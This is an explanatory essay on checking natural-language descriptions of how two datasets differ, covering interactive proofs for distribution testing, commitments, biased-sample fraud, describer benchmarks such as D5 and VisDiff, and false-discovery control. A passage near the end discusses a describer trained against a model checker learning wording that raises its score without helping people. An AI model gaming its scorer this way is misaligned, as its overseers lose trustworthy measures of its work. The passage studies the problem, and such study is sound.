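*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) introduced the setting, in which a *prover* who knows the whole dataset tries to convince a *verifier* of a claim about it. The verifier doesn't trust the prover and sees only random items and the prover's messages. Every item has one of $k$ possible types. For example, if the items are reports and the verifier records each one as the answers to five yes-or-no questions, $k$ is $2^5 = 32$. The dataset can then be represented by the share of items of each type, which gives $k$ numbers that add up to 1.

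The distance between datasets A and B is the total variation distance,

$$d(A,B) = \max_S \,[A(S) - B(S)],$$

where $S$ can be any set of types and $A(S)$ is the share of A's items whose type is in $S$. It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no type in common.

A protocol has to meet two conditions. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with probability at least 2/3. *Soundness* means that if the claim is far from true, the verifier accepts it with probability at most 1/3, no matter what the prover does or how much computing power it has. Repeating the protocol brings both error rates close to zero. The *sample complexity* is the number of items the verifier draws. Neither condition covers claims that are only slightly false, because distinguishing them from true claims could take arbitrarily many items.

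### Claims that stay expensive

Some claims need many items even with a prover's help. Chiesa and Gur proved this for uniformity, the claim that all $k$ types are equally common. However long the proof is, the verifier needs on the order of $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$ items, where $\varepsilon$ is the distance from uniformity that it has to detect. Tests without a prover are known to need that many items. A prover can't lower the number, because only one distribution is uniform and the verifier could therefore write an honest prover's proof itself.

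In *Verifying The Unseen*, Herman and Rothblum (2022) explain the intuition behind the square root by noting that the verifier learns nothing until it sees the same type twice. Suppose there are a million possible types, and either all of them are equally common or only half of them occur. In both cases, 100 draws contain no repeat about 99% of the time, and without a repeat the two cases look alike. With 1,000 draws, a repeat turns up about 39% of the time in the first case and 63% in the second, which gives the verifier some evidence.

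A prover helps more with support size, the number of types that occur at all, and with entropy, which measures how evenly the items are spread over the types. Without a prover, estimating either takes about $k/\log k$ items. Herman and Rothblum reduced this to about $\sqrt{k}$, apart from logarithmic factors, by having the verifier check a histogram of how many types are common, how many are rare, and so on. For a million types, that is roughly 1,000 items instead of 72,000, ignoring constants. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) extends the approach to nearly any property, assuming the prover can't break a standard kind of cryptographic hash.

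Entropy is one way to make "the reports are varied" precise. Herman and Rothblum note that an upper limit on entropy is easier to prove than a lower limit. A describer can therefore more easily prove that a dataset is repetitive than that it is varied.

Better access to the data also helps. Biswas and colleagues let the verifier pick two types and ask for a random item that belongs to one of them, which shows how much more common one type is than the other. With a prover, the number of queries then grows only as a power of $\log k$. But a prover who misstates every frequency by the same factor still gets all the ratios right, so the protocol also has to establish some frequencies directly.

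### One secret coin flip

The opposite claim, that two datasets differ, is much easier to prove. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, study a protocol that needs only one item per round. Here is how it works with the reports on two drugs.

1. The verifier flips a coin and keeps the result secret.
2. On heads it draws a random report on drug A, and on tails a random report on drug B.
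3. It sends the report to the prover without saying which dataset it came from.
4. The prover guesses the dataset.
5. The verifier accepts if the guess is right.

If A and B have the same mix of types, the report contains no information about the coin, and any prover is right half the time. If they differ, the prover can work out the set $S$ of types that are more common in A, and guess A whenever the report's type is in $S$. Its chance of being right is

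$$\tfrac12 A(S) + \tfrac12\,[1 - B(S)] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, d(A,B).$$

No strategy does better, because every way of guessing is a choice of a set $S$, perhaps at random. The number of rounds needed to tell this success rate from one half grows as $1/d^2$ and doesn't depend on $k$. At a distance of 0.5, the prover is right 75% of the time, and about 40 rounds keep both kinds of error near 5%.

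The same game works for correlations. To prove that two features of a report are correlated, the prover has to tell real pairs of features from pairs the verifier assembled from two different reports.

Herman and Rothblum had already described the coin flip in a paragraph of their 2022 work and traced it to research from the 1980s. Canonne and colleagues develop it for data sellers who want to show that a dataset is interesting without revealing much of it. They also have a version with two provers, each of whom knows only one dataset. The verifier sends the item to both, each replies with how common that type of item is in its own dataset, and the verifier guesses that the item came from the dataset with the higher figure.

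Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and for a fixed distance, the results compare as follows:

| Claim | Items without a prover | Items with a prover |
|---|---|---|
| All types are equally common | $\sqrt{k}$ | $\sqrt{k}$ |
| The types are far from equally common | at least $\sqrt{k}$ | constant |
| The support size or entropy has a given value | $k/\log k$ | $\sqrt{k}$ |
| A and B have the same mix of types | $k^{2/3}$ | at least $\sqrt{k}$ |
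| A and B have very different mixes | $k^{2/3}$ | constant |

How few items the verifier can draw depends on how much the prover knows. *Interactive proof systems for FARNESS*, by Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum, considers a prover that, like the verifier, has only random items. If there are $k$ types of item and the verifier draws on the order of $t$ items, the prover needs about $k/\sqrt{t}$. With a million types and $t = 100$, the prover needs about 100,000 items.

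### A predicate as a witness

These papers are about distributions and don't discuss descriptions in ordinary language, so applying their results to descriptions takes a small inference. Let $S$ be the set of items for which a yes-or-no predicate is true. The predicate's gap is $A(S) - B(S)$. The distance $d(A,B)$ is the largest such difference over all sets, so no predicate's gap can exceed it. If "mentions lack of legroom" has a gap of 30 points, the two datasets are at least 0.3 apart.

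The predicate is therefore a *witness*, something that may be hard to find but proves the claim once found. It contains the rule behind the prover's guesses, so the checker can apply the rule without consulting the prover. Testing it takes on the order of $1/\text{gap}^2$ items from each dataset, whatever $k$ is.

Counting is also more efficient than playing the game. In the paranoia example, where the prevalences are 6% and 2%, a prover who guesses "drug A" when a report mentions paranoia and "drug B" otherwise is right 52% of the time. Telling 52% from 50% with an 80% chance of success takes about 4,900 rounds, whereas comparing the two prevalences takes 746 reports in all. The game takes longer because 96% of the reports don't mention paranoia, and guesses about those are little better than coin flips.

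Another advantage is that the reports stay with the checker. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) ask in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* why a verifier who doesn't trust the prover's claims should trust the prover with sensitive data. They show that under strict enough privacy limits, keeping the verifier's random choices secret brings essentially no benefit in one-round protocols.

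Without help, a verifier needs on the order of $k/\log k$ items to establish that at most half of $k$ possible types occur. Chiesa and Gur have the prover list the types that do occur, and the verifier rejects the list if it draws an item whose type is missing. This takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ items, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of items that the list may miss. For example, if a describer says that every complaint falls under one of 40 headings, and 300 random complaints all do, then we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all complaints fall outside those headings.

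"There is no difference" has no such witness, because it is a claim about every set $S$. Even if paranoia is equally common on both drugs, insomnia may differ. Suppose the checker records each report as the answers to 40 yes-or-no questions. Then $k$ is about 1.1 trillion, and even with a prover's help, showing that the two mixes are the same takes on the order of a million reports. A describer can instead make a narrower claim, such as "none of these 60 complaints differs by more than 5 points". By the union bound, 3,114 reports on each drug are enough to estimate all 60 gaps to within 5 points.

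The claim "Paranoia is the *biggest* difference" lies in between. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies how to verify that a classification rule is approximately correct, which in the general case means nearly as accurate as the best rule in a given class. A predicate with a gap is a rule for classifying reports as A or B, and the predicate with the largest gap is the most accurate. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (2022) proves that the verifier needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{v}/\varepsilon^2$ items, where $v$ is the class's VC dimension, a measure of how many different ways its rules can sort things. Showing that one predicate is the best therefore takes more items when the class of rival predicates is richer, although the number needed to test that predicate's own gap stays the same.

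An honest describer can also fail because some real differences have no short description. Chiesa and Gur proved that for any property, the length of a written proof in bits times the number of items checked must be at least on the order of the number of items needed without a proof. Otherwise a verifier with no prover could try every possible proof on the same items. For pairs of datasets, this means a written description checked on a few items can't reveal every difference unless it is allowed to grow very long as $k$ grows. If drug A makes a hundred complaints slightly more common, the distance may be large even though no short predicate has a large gap. A failed check therefore counts against the description but doesn't show that the datasets are alike.

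### Describe first, then draw

By the same counting argument used for possible proofs, a check needs many more items if the describer sees the sample before writing. If the describer can then choose any ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000, the estimate has to hold for all $1000^{10}$ possible sentences. For a margin of 5 points, the union bound raises Hoeffding's 738 items to about 14,550. Requiring the describer to write the sentence before anyone draws the sample avoids this increase.

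The sample must be drawn after the description is fixed, but the describer can already know the items. The prover in these protocols knows the entire dataset and still can't exploit a sample that nobody has drawn yet. So a describer that has read every report can be checked fairly on a fresh random sample of the same reports, as long as its claim is only about them. A claim about patients in general still needs to be checked on held-out reports.

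The verifier also has to control how the sample is drawn. Suppose a company lets a computer pick the sample but chooses the random seed, the number that determines the computer's choices. If there is no real gap, a 95% interval lies entirely above zero in about 2.5% of samples. A company that tries 100 seeds therefore has a 92% chance of finding at least one such sample. It can then publish that seed as proof that the draw was random.

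These rules are easy to follow if the doctor has the reports. If the company keeps them, it could alter them after hearing which ones the doctor wants. Cryptographers prevent this with a *commitment*. The company numbers the reports and publishes a short fingerprint of the collection, which would no longer match if anyone changed a report. The doctor then picks numbers at random, and the company hands over the reports with those numbers, along with proof that they match the fingerprint. Canonne and colleagues suggest using a commitment to get the few trusted items their verifier needs. In a stronger scheme, which they leave to future work, the prover computes a proof over the full dataset and the verifier spot-checks it.

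A commitment can't show that the company included every report it received, or that the reports are genuine. The doctor should also treat any report the company fails to produce as evidence against the claim, because otherwise the company could withhold reports that contradict it.

### Genuine items, chosen to mislead

Quotations picked by the describer prove only that examples exist. The company in the running example has 10,000 reports, 600 of which mention paranoia. It could pick 200 genuine reports so that any share of them, from 0% to 100%, mentions paranoia.

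*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows that checking whether such a set looks odd gives a reader little protection. The paper considers a lender that treats men and women differently and publishes part of its records as evidence of fairness. It measures unfairness as the difference between the two groups' approval rates, which is a gap in prevalence.

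The crude way to fake fairness is to sort the records into four groups, by sex and decision, and publish however many from each make the decisions look fair. This can distort other features, such as age or postcode, and an auditor who knows what those should look like may notice. Fukuchi and colleagues keep the same quotas but choose records that make the published set as similar as possible to the full dataset. They measure similarity by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total change needed to turn one set into the other. Finding the best set is a standard optimisation problem that takes a few seconds for a few thousand records.

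They tested the method on simulated loans and two real datasets, against a detector that had its own independent sample from the true distribution. In every experiment, the lender could find a set that looked fair and scored low on the measures of fraud. They also proved a limit on how well the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect the selection, even when the detector knows the true distribution exactly. The proof doesn't cover every test. But an auditor who can draw a few hundred random records, including the lender's decisions, doesn't need to detect the fraud, because those records show the lender's real gap directly.

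### Where language departs from the theory

The theory assumes a known list of possible types, and free text has none. Nearly every patient's report is unique. If someone splits 10,000 unique reports into two random halves, the distance between the halves is 1, the maximum, because no text appears in both. A prover who remembers which report went where wins the coin game every time, although the halves don't differ in any way that matters to a doctor. A short predicate avoids this problem if the checker applies it to the text alone. For example, "mentions paranoia" would have a gap close to zero between the two halves.

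The theory also assumes that membership of $S$ is a plain fact, but a checker sometimes misjudges a report. Suppose that, for both drugs, it wrongly finds paranoia in 10% of the reports that don't mention it and misses it in 10% of those that do. A real gap of 4 points then shrinks to 3.2, and the check needs more reports. Errors that differ between the drugs are worse. If the checker wrongly finds paranoia in an extra 3% of the reports on drug A only, it will find a gap of about 3 points where none exists, and a larger sample will only make the false result look more certain. Hiding the drug's name from the checker prevents errors that come from knowing it, much as the secret coin keeps the prover from knowing the right answer.

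A dishonest describer can also exploit vague wording after the draw. If the count comes out too low, it can argue that some doubtful reports should have counted as paranoia. Fixing the description in advance therefore has to include fixing what its words cover, with rulings on borderline examples.

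## Experiments in which the true description is known

Checking a description against random items can show whether it is true, but not whether the describer missed a larger difference. Researchers can test for this with pairs of datasets whose difference they already know. They either build a pair, for example with sports articles in one dataset and art articles in the other, or use a dataset that people have already sorted into labelled classes. The describer sees the items but not the answer, and a person or a model then compares its output with the known answer, the *reference description*. Anthropic tested Clio, its tool for summarising users' conversations, this way on synthetic data.

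### Sixty guesses, ten texts at a time

In 2022, Zhong and colleagues used 54 datasets in which people had sorted texts into two classes, such as messages that express a need for water and messages that don't. Each dataset came with at least one reference description of the first class. Their system tried to recover that description in four steps.

1. A small language model learns to tell the classes apart. Some of the later prompts use only the texts it classifies most confidently, because these show the difference most clearly.
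2. GPT-3 reads five texts from each class and completes a sentence about how they differ. Thirty prompts with different texts, each used twice, give 60 candidate descriptions.
3. A second model, the checker, judges each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each class. It judges every pair in both orders, which cancels any tendency to favour the text that comes first.
4. The system outputs the five candidates that sorted the pairs best.

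Zhong and colleagues then compared the best of the five with the reference, without knowing which version of the system had written it.

| Version of the system | Same meaning | Same or close meaning | Share of the 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, no checker | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| The same, re-ranked by the checker | 11 | 17 | 31% |
| The same, re-ranked and fine-tuned | 22 | 33 | 61% |
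| GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, re-ranked and fine-tuned | 31 | 41 | 76% |

The first two rows use the same describer. Its 60 candidates often included a good description, which the checker picked out. Fine-tuning means further training on 302 descriptions, each with texts that fit it and texts that don't. A system that could only repeat those 302 descriptions came close on 10 of the 54 datasets, so memorisation explains little of the improvement. Zhong and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned describer without the checker, so it is unclear how much re-ranking still helps once the describer is good.

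The checker was better at finding a good shortlist than at picking the best description from it. The best system's top-ranked description had the same meaning as the reference for 13 datasets, while at least one of its five descriptions did for 31.

### When the reference is wrong

These scores assume that the reference description is correct. It was wrong for a dataset that was supposed to test subjectivity but whose sentences came from film reviews and plot summaries. The references were about subjective opinions and objective descriptions, so the system's two correct answers got the lowest rating, "unrelated". These were two of the best system's six outright misses, and counting them as correct would raise its score from 76% to 80%. Some of the other misses were real errors, such as when the system's best description of a class of questions about an entity was "contains a word that rhymes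 with 'tree'".

Zhong and colleagues also compared the system's descriptions with human ones without a trusted reference. One of them read 20 sentences from each of ten clusters of Wikipedia text, wrote a description of each cluster, and then picked the best of the system's five. Crowdworkers used each description to sort pairs of sentences. They were right 80% of the time with the system's descriptions and 77% with the human ones, equivalent to gaps of 60 and 54 points. A test with ten clusters and one human expert is evidence that the system was competitive, but not that it was better.

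Even with a good reference, someone has to decide what counts as a match. A standard automatic measure of sentence similarity gave the best system 0.930 and the worst 0.899, although one had come close on 41 datasets and the other on 4. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, supplemented the comparison of wordings with a comparison of the items that the two descriptions pick out. If $R$ is the set of items that fit the reference and $S$ the set that fits the system's description, the score is

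$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|R \cap S|}{|R| + |S|},$$

which is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

The two kinds of score can differ a lot. For a group of encyclopedia articles with the reference "athlete", the system wrote "sports". The wording received half marks, but $F_1$ was 0.98, so the two descriptions select almost the same articles. For both "animal" and "plant", the closest description was "a specific species of plant or animal". It matches nearly every article in each group, but it matches twice as many articles as either group contains, so $F_1$ was about 0.65 for "animal" and 0.68 for "plant". Someone exploring the collection might find the broader description just as useful.

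The 2024 system searches for a whole set of predicates at once, such as one for each topic in a collection. It converts every text into a list of numbers and finds the direction in this space that best explains how the texts are grouped. A language model then reads texts ordered along that direction and proposes predicates that would explain the order. The system keeps the predicate that fits best, discards the least useful one in its set, and repeats the process. Across five collections with known topics, the average $F_1$ was 0.64, compared with 0.27 for a language model that read some of the texts and listed predicates. The average score for wording improved less, from 0.45 to 0.57. A model judge decided which texts fit the system's predicates, so the judge's mistakes also affect $F_1$.

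### A difference beside a more obvious one

Real datasets usually differ in several ways, and the user cares about only some of them. To test whether a describer can find the relevant difference, Zhong and colleagues built SYND5, which contains 300 synthetic problems for D5. Each problem has two sets, A and B, of ten texts each, written by language models, with two planted differences between the sets. For example, every text in A is in English and every text in B is in French, while 60%, 80% or all of the texts in A are about sports and the same share of B is about art. If the user's stated goal is to compare topics, the answer "is in English" counts as wrong, although it is true and more obvious.

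GPT-4 with a stated goal and a checker gave a description equivalent to the true one in 27% of the problems. Its accuracy fell to 8% without the checker and to 15% without the goal. Adding the checker to an older model, text-davinci-003, raised accuracy from 4% to 12%, so checking roughly tripled the accuracy of both models. Part of the benefit of the goal is built into the test, because without the goal the describer has no information about which of two true differences counts as correct.

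The 27% also depends on a strict definition of success, under which the system gives one answer to each problem and that answer must be equivalent to the reference. The score rises to 53% if similar answers also count, and falls to 23% if a different model judges equivalence. On a version of the test made from real *New York Times* articles, GPT-4 scored 55%. The order of the systems' main variants mostly held across these changes, so it is more informative than any single percentage.

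### Turning a statement about a dataset into a predicate

A description may identify the right difference between two groups but be worded so that it can't be checked against a single sample. When D5 compared popular definitions on the slang website Urban Dictionary with the others, it proposed that the popular ones are "more likely to include slang or colloquial terms", which makes no sense as a description of one definition. Zhong and colleagues therefore used software to find comparative words such as "more" and "longer", and had GPT-3 rewrite the sentences that contained them. GPT-3 changed this description to "includes slang or colloquial terms", which is true or false of each definition. The gap in prevalence then measures how much more often it is true of the popular definitions than of the others.

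Some rewrites change the claim. In one of the examples given to GPT-3, "contain longer sentences than those from group B" becomes "contain long sentences". The measured gap between the datasets then depends on the checker's threshold for "long". If sentences average 12 words in one dataset and 10 in the other, a checker with a threshold of 40 words may find no gap. The pairwise judgments in the 2022 system avoid this problem.

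Removing comparatives doesn't catch every claim about a whole dataset. Given reviews of two airlines, D5 produced the predicate "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Suppose 20% of each airline's reviewers complain about its staff. Hardly any reviews of the other airline will mention American's staff, so the predicate will have a gap of about 20 points. The checker can therefore judge every review correctly and still confirm the false impression that American's staff are worse. Without the airline's name, the gap would be zero. Zhong and colleagues left this kind of rewriting to future systems, but a person can do it by removing everything from the predicate that identifies the dataset.

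### Human ratings where nobody knows the answer

SYND5 can show whether D5 finds planted differences. To see what D5 finds in real text, Zhong and colleagues also gathered OPEND5, 675 real comparisons without known answers, such as song lyrics from different decades and speeches by different presidents. For each problem, D5 generates 60 candidates about one dataset, then does the same for the other. A model judge estimates the gap for each candidate, and D5 keeps the candidate only if a t-test gives a p-value of at most 0.001. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap that large when there is no real one. This left 3,296 findings, about five for each problem.

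The paper gives the average size as 17,000 texts per pair of datasets in one place and 17,000 per dataset in another. The reported total of 4.4 million distinct texts doesn't show which is right. Even the lower figure would give 11 million texts for 675 problems, so the problems must share many texts. The difference hardly affects the size of a sample, but judging both datasets completely would cost about $6,000 under the first figure and about $12,000 under the second.

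The crowdworkers' ratings supported 13 of the 21 findings that Zhong and colleagues sent to them. The thirteenth has a p-value of 0.070, slightly above the cutoff of 0.062 that their stated procedure gives for that rank among 21 tests. The rate of 13 in 21 is weak evidence about the other 3,275 findings, since the group picked the 21 by hand, partly because they seemed likely to pass. One of the 13 can be checked against a known answer. When D5 compared news headlines from 2019 and 2020, it reported that the 2020 headlines more often discuss the coronavirus.

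The model judge overstated the gap for all 13 findings, with an average estimate of 0.29 compared with the crowdworkers' 0.12. This may be partly because the judge worked on the same half of the data from which D5 had written the findings, whereas the crowdworkers saw held-out texts. The crowdworkers could also hedge by answering "likely yes", counted as 0.75, or "likely no", counted as 0.25. If they did so on every text, a real gap of 0.30 would come out as 0.15. But some of the excess probably comes from texts that the judge wrongly marked as fitting the description.

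The exaggeration also weakened the human test. Zhong and colleagues chose the number of texts for each finding so that a gap as large as the judge estimated would be clearly significant. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so if the true gap is 2.5 times smaller than expected, the test needs about six times as many texts. Some of the eight findings that failed may therefore be true.

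### Images, rare patterns and subgroups

The same method works for images. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues built VisDiff and tested it on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023). They made 150 of the pairs by asking GPT-4 for pairs of phrases and downloading the top 100 search results for each phrase. One of the hard pairs is "people practicing yoga in a mountainous setting" and "people meditating in a mountainous setting". The search phrase is treated as the true description of each set, so any mistakes by the search engine become errors in the test.

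VisDiff captions 20 images from each set, has GPT-4 propose differences from the captions, and ranks the proposals using all the images. On the 50 hard pairs of sets, it scored 61% for its first answer and 80% for the best of its first five. These are average marks, with half a mark for a partial match, so the share of exact matches is probably lower. GPT-4 gave the marks, which correlated at 0.80 with the average marks of four people.

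The choice of checker mattered as much here as with text. The best checker was CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase. When Dunlap and colleagues instead had a language model check the same proposals by reading captions, the score for the first answer on the hard pairs fell from 61% to 31%. A caption may leave out the detail that matters. CLIP also gives a graded score, which can show slight differences that a yes-or-no answer would hide.

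Two later papers modify the approach. In *CCDiff*, Bisht, Li and colleagues use statistics to select the differences from a ready-made list of concepts, to rely less on language models. They report matching or exceeding the results of earlier systems on the same benchmark, at more than twice the speed. In *ImageSet2Text*, Riccio, Galati and colleagues adapt the approach to describe a single set of images and use CLIP to verify what goes into the description.

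Sparse autoencoders are a popular new tool for analysing text. These networks convert a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, most of which respond to one recognisable concept. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) count how often each feature occurs in two datasets and report the features whose frequencies differ most. In tests where the true differences were known, the top five features scored an average of 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of voice, with half marks for related answers.

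They also planted patterns in 10 of 1,000 texts, such as Croatian texts full of emojis. Counting features found the patterns, but a language model given all 1,000 texts at once found them in only some runs, depending on the order of the texts. A small sample would probably miss a pattern this rare, but the model was unreliable even with every text in its input.

Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) ran the most demanding test so far in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*. They used summaries of US Congress bills and planted differences between two datasets within subgroups of the bills. Among health bills, for example, one dataset might have those on mental health and the other those on the drug industry. In a harder version, the relevant subjects make up only a fifth of one dataset. In another, a difference reverses over time, so a subject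 belongs to dataset A before 2011 and to dataset B afterwards.

| What writes the descriptions | Subgroups equally common | Subgroups rare in one dataset | Direction reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model shown the right examples | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| The better of two new methods that use the subgroups | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| The same kind of method, ignoring the subgroups | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
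| A language model shown arbitrary examples | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| A language model shown a sample with subgroup labels | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The first and fourth rows show how to read these marks. A model given the right examples gets only about 0.75, because it words the answer differently, and a model given arbitrary examples gets up to 0.42, mostly for naming a related subject. A mark of 0.73 is therefore close to the best possible result, while a mark of 0.4 may be almost no evidence that the model found the right description.

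Direct prompting did badly in the last row because the prompt contains only a sample, and the model tends to describe whatever is most common in it. The successful methods compare the datasets within each subgroup before a language model writes anything. But the researcher has to specify which subgroups matter, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't identify those subgroups.

Checking random items from the whole of both datasets can also miss differences that reverse over time. If a subject is common in A before 2011 and equally common in B afterwards, the overall difference in how often A and B mention it is zero. The check would correctly reject the claim that A mentions the subject more, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the datasets treat it alike.

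Language models are not always poor describers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) studies how to describe the differences between two AI models from their answers to 1,000 real users' prompts. A language model notes the differences in each pair of answers, then the system groups similar notes and summarises each group. As the title indicates, this method was competitive with a sparse autoencoder. Unlike the failed prompting in the bill experiment, it has the language model read every pair separately before the system summarises the differences.

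### Training a describer against its checker

Since a checker can pick the best of 60 descriptions, developers can also use its scores to train the describer. In a small self-training experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave Flan-T5 four texts from each of two clusters and had it write eight descriptions of how the clusters differed. The same model then scored all eight on the same texts. The researchers trained it on the highest-scoring descriptions from 30,000 such problems. The improvement was five times as large when measured by the model's own scores as when measured by crowdworkers' ratings.

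Selection alone can produce this pattern. Write the checker's score as $V' = V + e$, where $V$ is the description's real validity and $e$ is the checker's error. The winner tends to have a high $V$, but it also tends to have a high $e$. If the two are independent and follow bell curves with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, then the share of the winner's average lead that is real is

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

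If the errors have the same variance as the real validities, half of the lead comes from error. If they had four times the variance, only a fifth of the lead would be real. Training makes this worse when the errors are systematic. For example, if the checker tends to accept vague descriptions, the describer learns to write vague descriptions.

Transluce has trained a describer to say which inputs make a particular neuron in a language model fire. These descriptions can be checked against a firmer standard, the neuron's recorded activity. A second model reads each description and predicts where the neuron will fire, and the training program scores the description by comparing those predictions with the recording. A describer built on a model with 8 billion parameters and trained on high-scoring descriptions did better than GPT-4, which is probably at least ten times larger.

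One objection is that, with enough training, such a describer will learn to write descriptions that get high scores from the scoring model but don't help people. Transluce replies that the score depends on whether a model's predictions match what the neuron did, not on a model's opinion of the description. It concedes that a describer can still raise its score by choosing wording that the predicting model happens to handle well, and that this probably happens. Higher-scoring descriptions did seem better in a comparison with human-written descriptions and in manual spot checks.

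This answers the objection only in part, and the same partial answer is available for datasets, because the dataset each item came from is also recorded. If a checker that isn't given the source answers yes much more often for held-out items from A than for those from B, then the datasets differ in something the checker responds to, though it may not be what the description means to a person. Suppose the checker answers yes to "mentions lack of legroom" for almost any angry review. Then it will count many more legroom complaints for an airline with angrier passengers, and training will reward the describer for reporting that difference. Flan-T5's scores in the self-training experiment didn't provide even this limited guarantee, because they came from the same eight texts that the descriptions were written to fit.

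Developers can therefore train on a model's scores but should measure progress with human judgments that they keep out of training. The crowdworkers supplied these judgments in the self-training experiment.

### How planted differences compare with real ones

Planting a difference lets researchers measure coverage, at least of what they planted. It also allows a fair comparison of describers, because they all face the same problem. The main difficulty is applying the scores to other datasets.

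Planted differences are usually much larger than real ones. In SYND5 the gaps run from about 60 to 100 points, while in the 13 real findings that the crowdworkers supported, the estimated gaps run from 3 to 21 points. A success rate on planted differences is therefore weak evidence of success on real ones, and weaker still for a side effect with a gap of 4 points. Planted differences are also easy to put into words, because somebody had to write them down to plant them, whereas real differences may have no short name. Xu and colleagues point out that their references come from the subjects of bills and may not cover the range of language that researchers study.

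These tests can't reliably count false findings either. A finding that nobody planted may be false, or it may be a real difference that the researchers didn't know about, as with the film reviews. The only way to tell is to check the items. A match with the reference also doesn't show that a finding is useful, so Xu and colleagues asked experts to rate helpfulness. On speeches in Congress and transcripts of mathematics lessons, the descriptions that only their new method produced averaged 3.1 out of 5, against 2.5 for those that only the older method produced. Each average covers just five descriptions and two experts per subject.

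A user can get a more relevant success rate by planting a difference in the dataset at hand, much as Jiang and colleagues did with their ten texts. The doctor could replace 400 of the 10,000 reports on drug A with reports that mention hiccups, which neither drug causes, and run the describer again. The replacements should resemble real reports in length and style, or the describer may pick up on differences in these instead. Repeating this with other symptoms and fewer replacements would show how large a gap has to be before the describer usually finds it. If it finds nine out of ten planted gaps of 4 percentage points, its failure to mention a similar side effect is fairly good evidence that the drugs don't differ by that much in how often reports mention it.

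## Experiments on false findings when many descriptions are tested

How many of a describer's findings are false depends heavily on how many candidate descriptions somebody tried before reporting the ones that fit.

### Why the best of sixty looks too good

Suppose drugs A and B have the same side effects, and a describer reads 20 reports on each. It considers 60 unrelated predicates, each true of 30% of all reports on either drug, and picks the one with the largest gap between the two sets of reports. With so few reports, each measured gap has a standard error of about 14.5 percentage points. The largest of 60 such errors averages about 2.3 standard errors, so the chosen predicate will typically show a gap of about 34 points even though the true gap is zero.

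The same predicate's gap averages zero on held-out reports, because those reports were not used to choose the predicate. This is the reason for testing on held-out data, even when the winning description sounds sensible.

A held-out set can still be too small to support a claim. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers selected sparse autoencoder features on one part of the text and judged them on another. The twelve features that first looked most selective depended on words that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text. Small counts produce extreme percentages most easily, so ranking by selectivity favours the features with the least evidence. The researchers then required at least 60 occurrences before scoring a feature.

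### Three false findings in sixty

Held-out items make the test of one description fair, but they don't prevent the false findings that come from testing many. A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that there is no gap between the two datasets. The p-value is the chance of measuring a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. When there is no gap, the p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. If a checker tests 60 false claims at this level, about three will pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 95%.

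The number of false findings grows with the number of candidates tested. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who searches 32,000 features for ones related to sentiment. Even if none were related, about 1,600 would pass a significance test at the 5% level by chance.

Three false findings do more harm when fewer true ones accompany them. Suppose 10 of the 60 claims are true and the test detects 80% of true claims. On average, the checker then accepts 8 true claims and 2.5 false ones, so about a quarter of the accepted claims are false. If only 2 of the 60 are true, then with the same test and cutoff, nearly two thirds of the accepted claims are false.

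The union bound avoids this by testing each claim at 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it also rejects many true claims. D5's cutoff of 0.001 was nearly as strict. Someone who wants leads to follow up may accept a few false ones if they know roughly how many to expect.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard way of controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted claims that are false. For $m$ claims and a target rate $q$, it works as follows.

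1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $i$-th smallest with $iq/m$.
3. Find the largest $i$ for which the p-value is no higher than this limit.
4. Accept that claim and every claim with a smaller p-value.

Here are the five smallest p-values in a made-up set of 20 tests with $q = 0.05$. The other 15 are all above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
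| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0040 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0075 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.0125 | No |

The third claim misses its own limit, but the procedure accepts it because the fourth meets its limit. The union bound would accept only the first claim, and a plain 5% test would accept all five.

The limits come from estimating the share of accepted claims that are false. If a checker accepts every p-value up to $t$, it accepts at most about $mt$ false claims by chance. If it accepts $i$ claims in total, the false share is at most about $mt/i$. Keeping this estimate at or below $q$ requires $t \le iq/m$.

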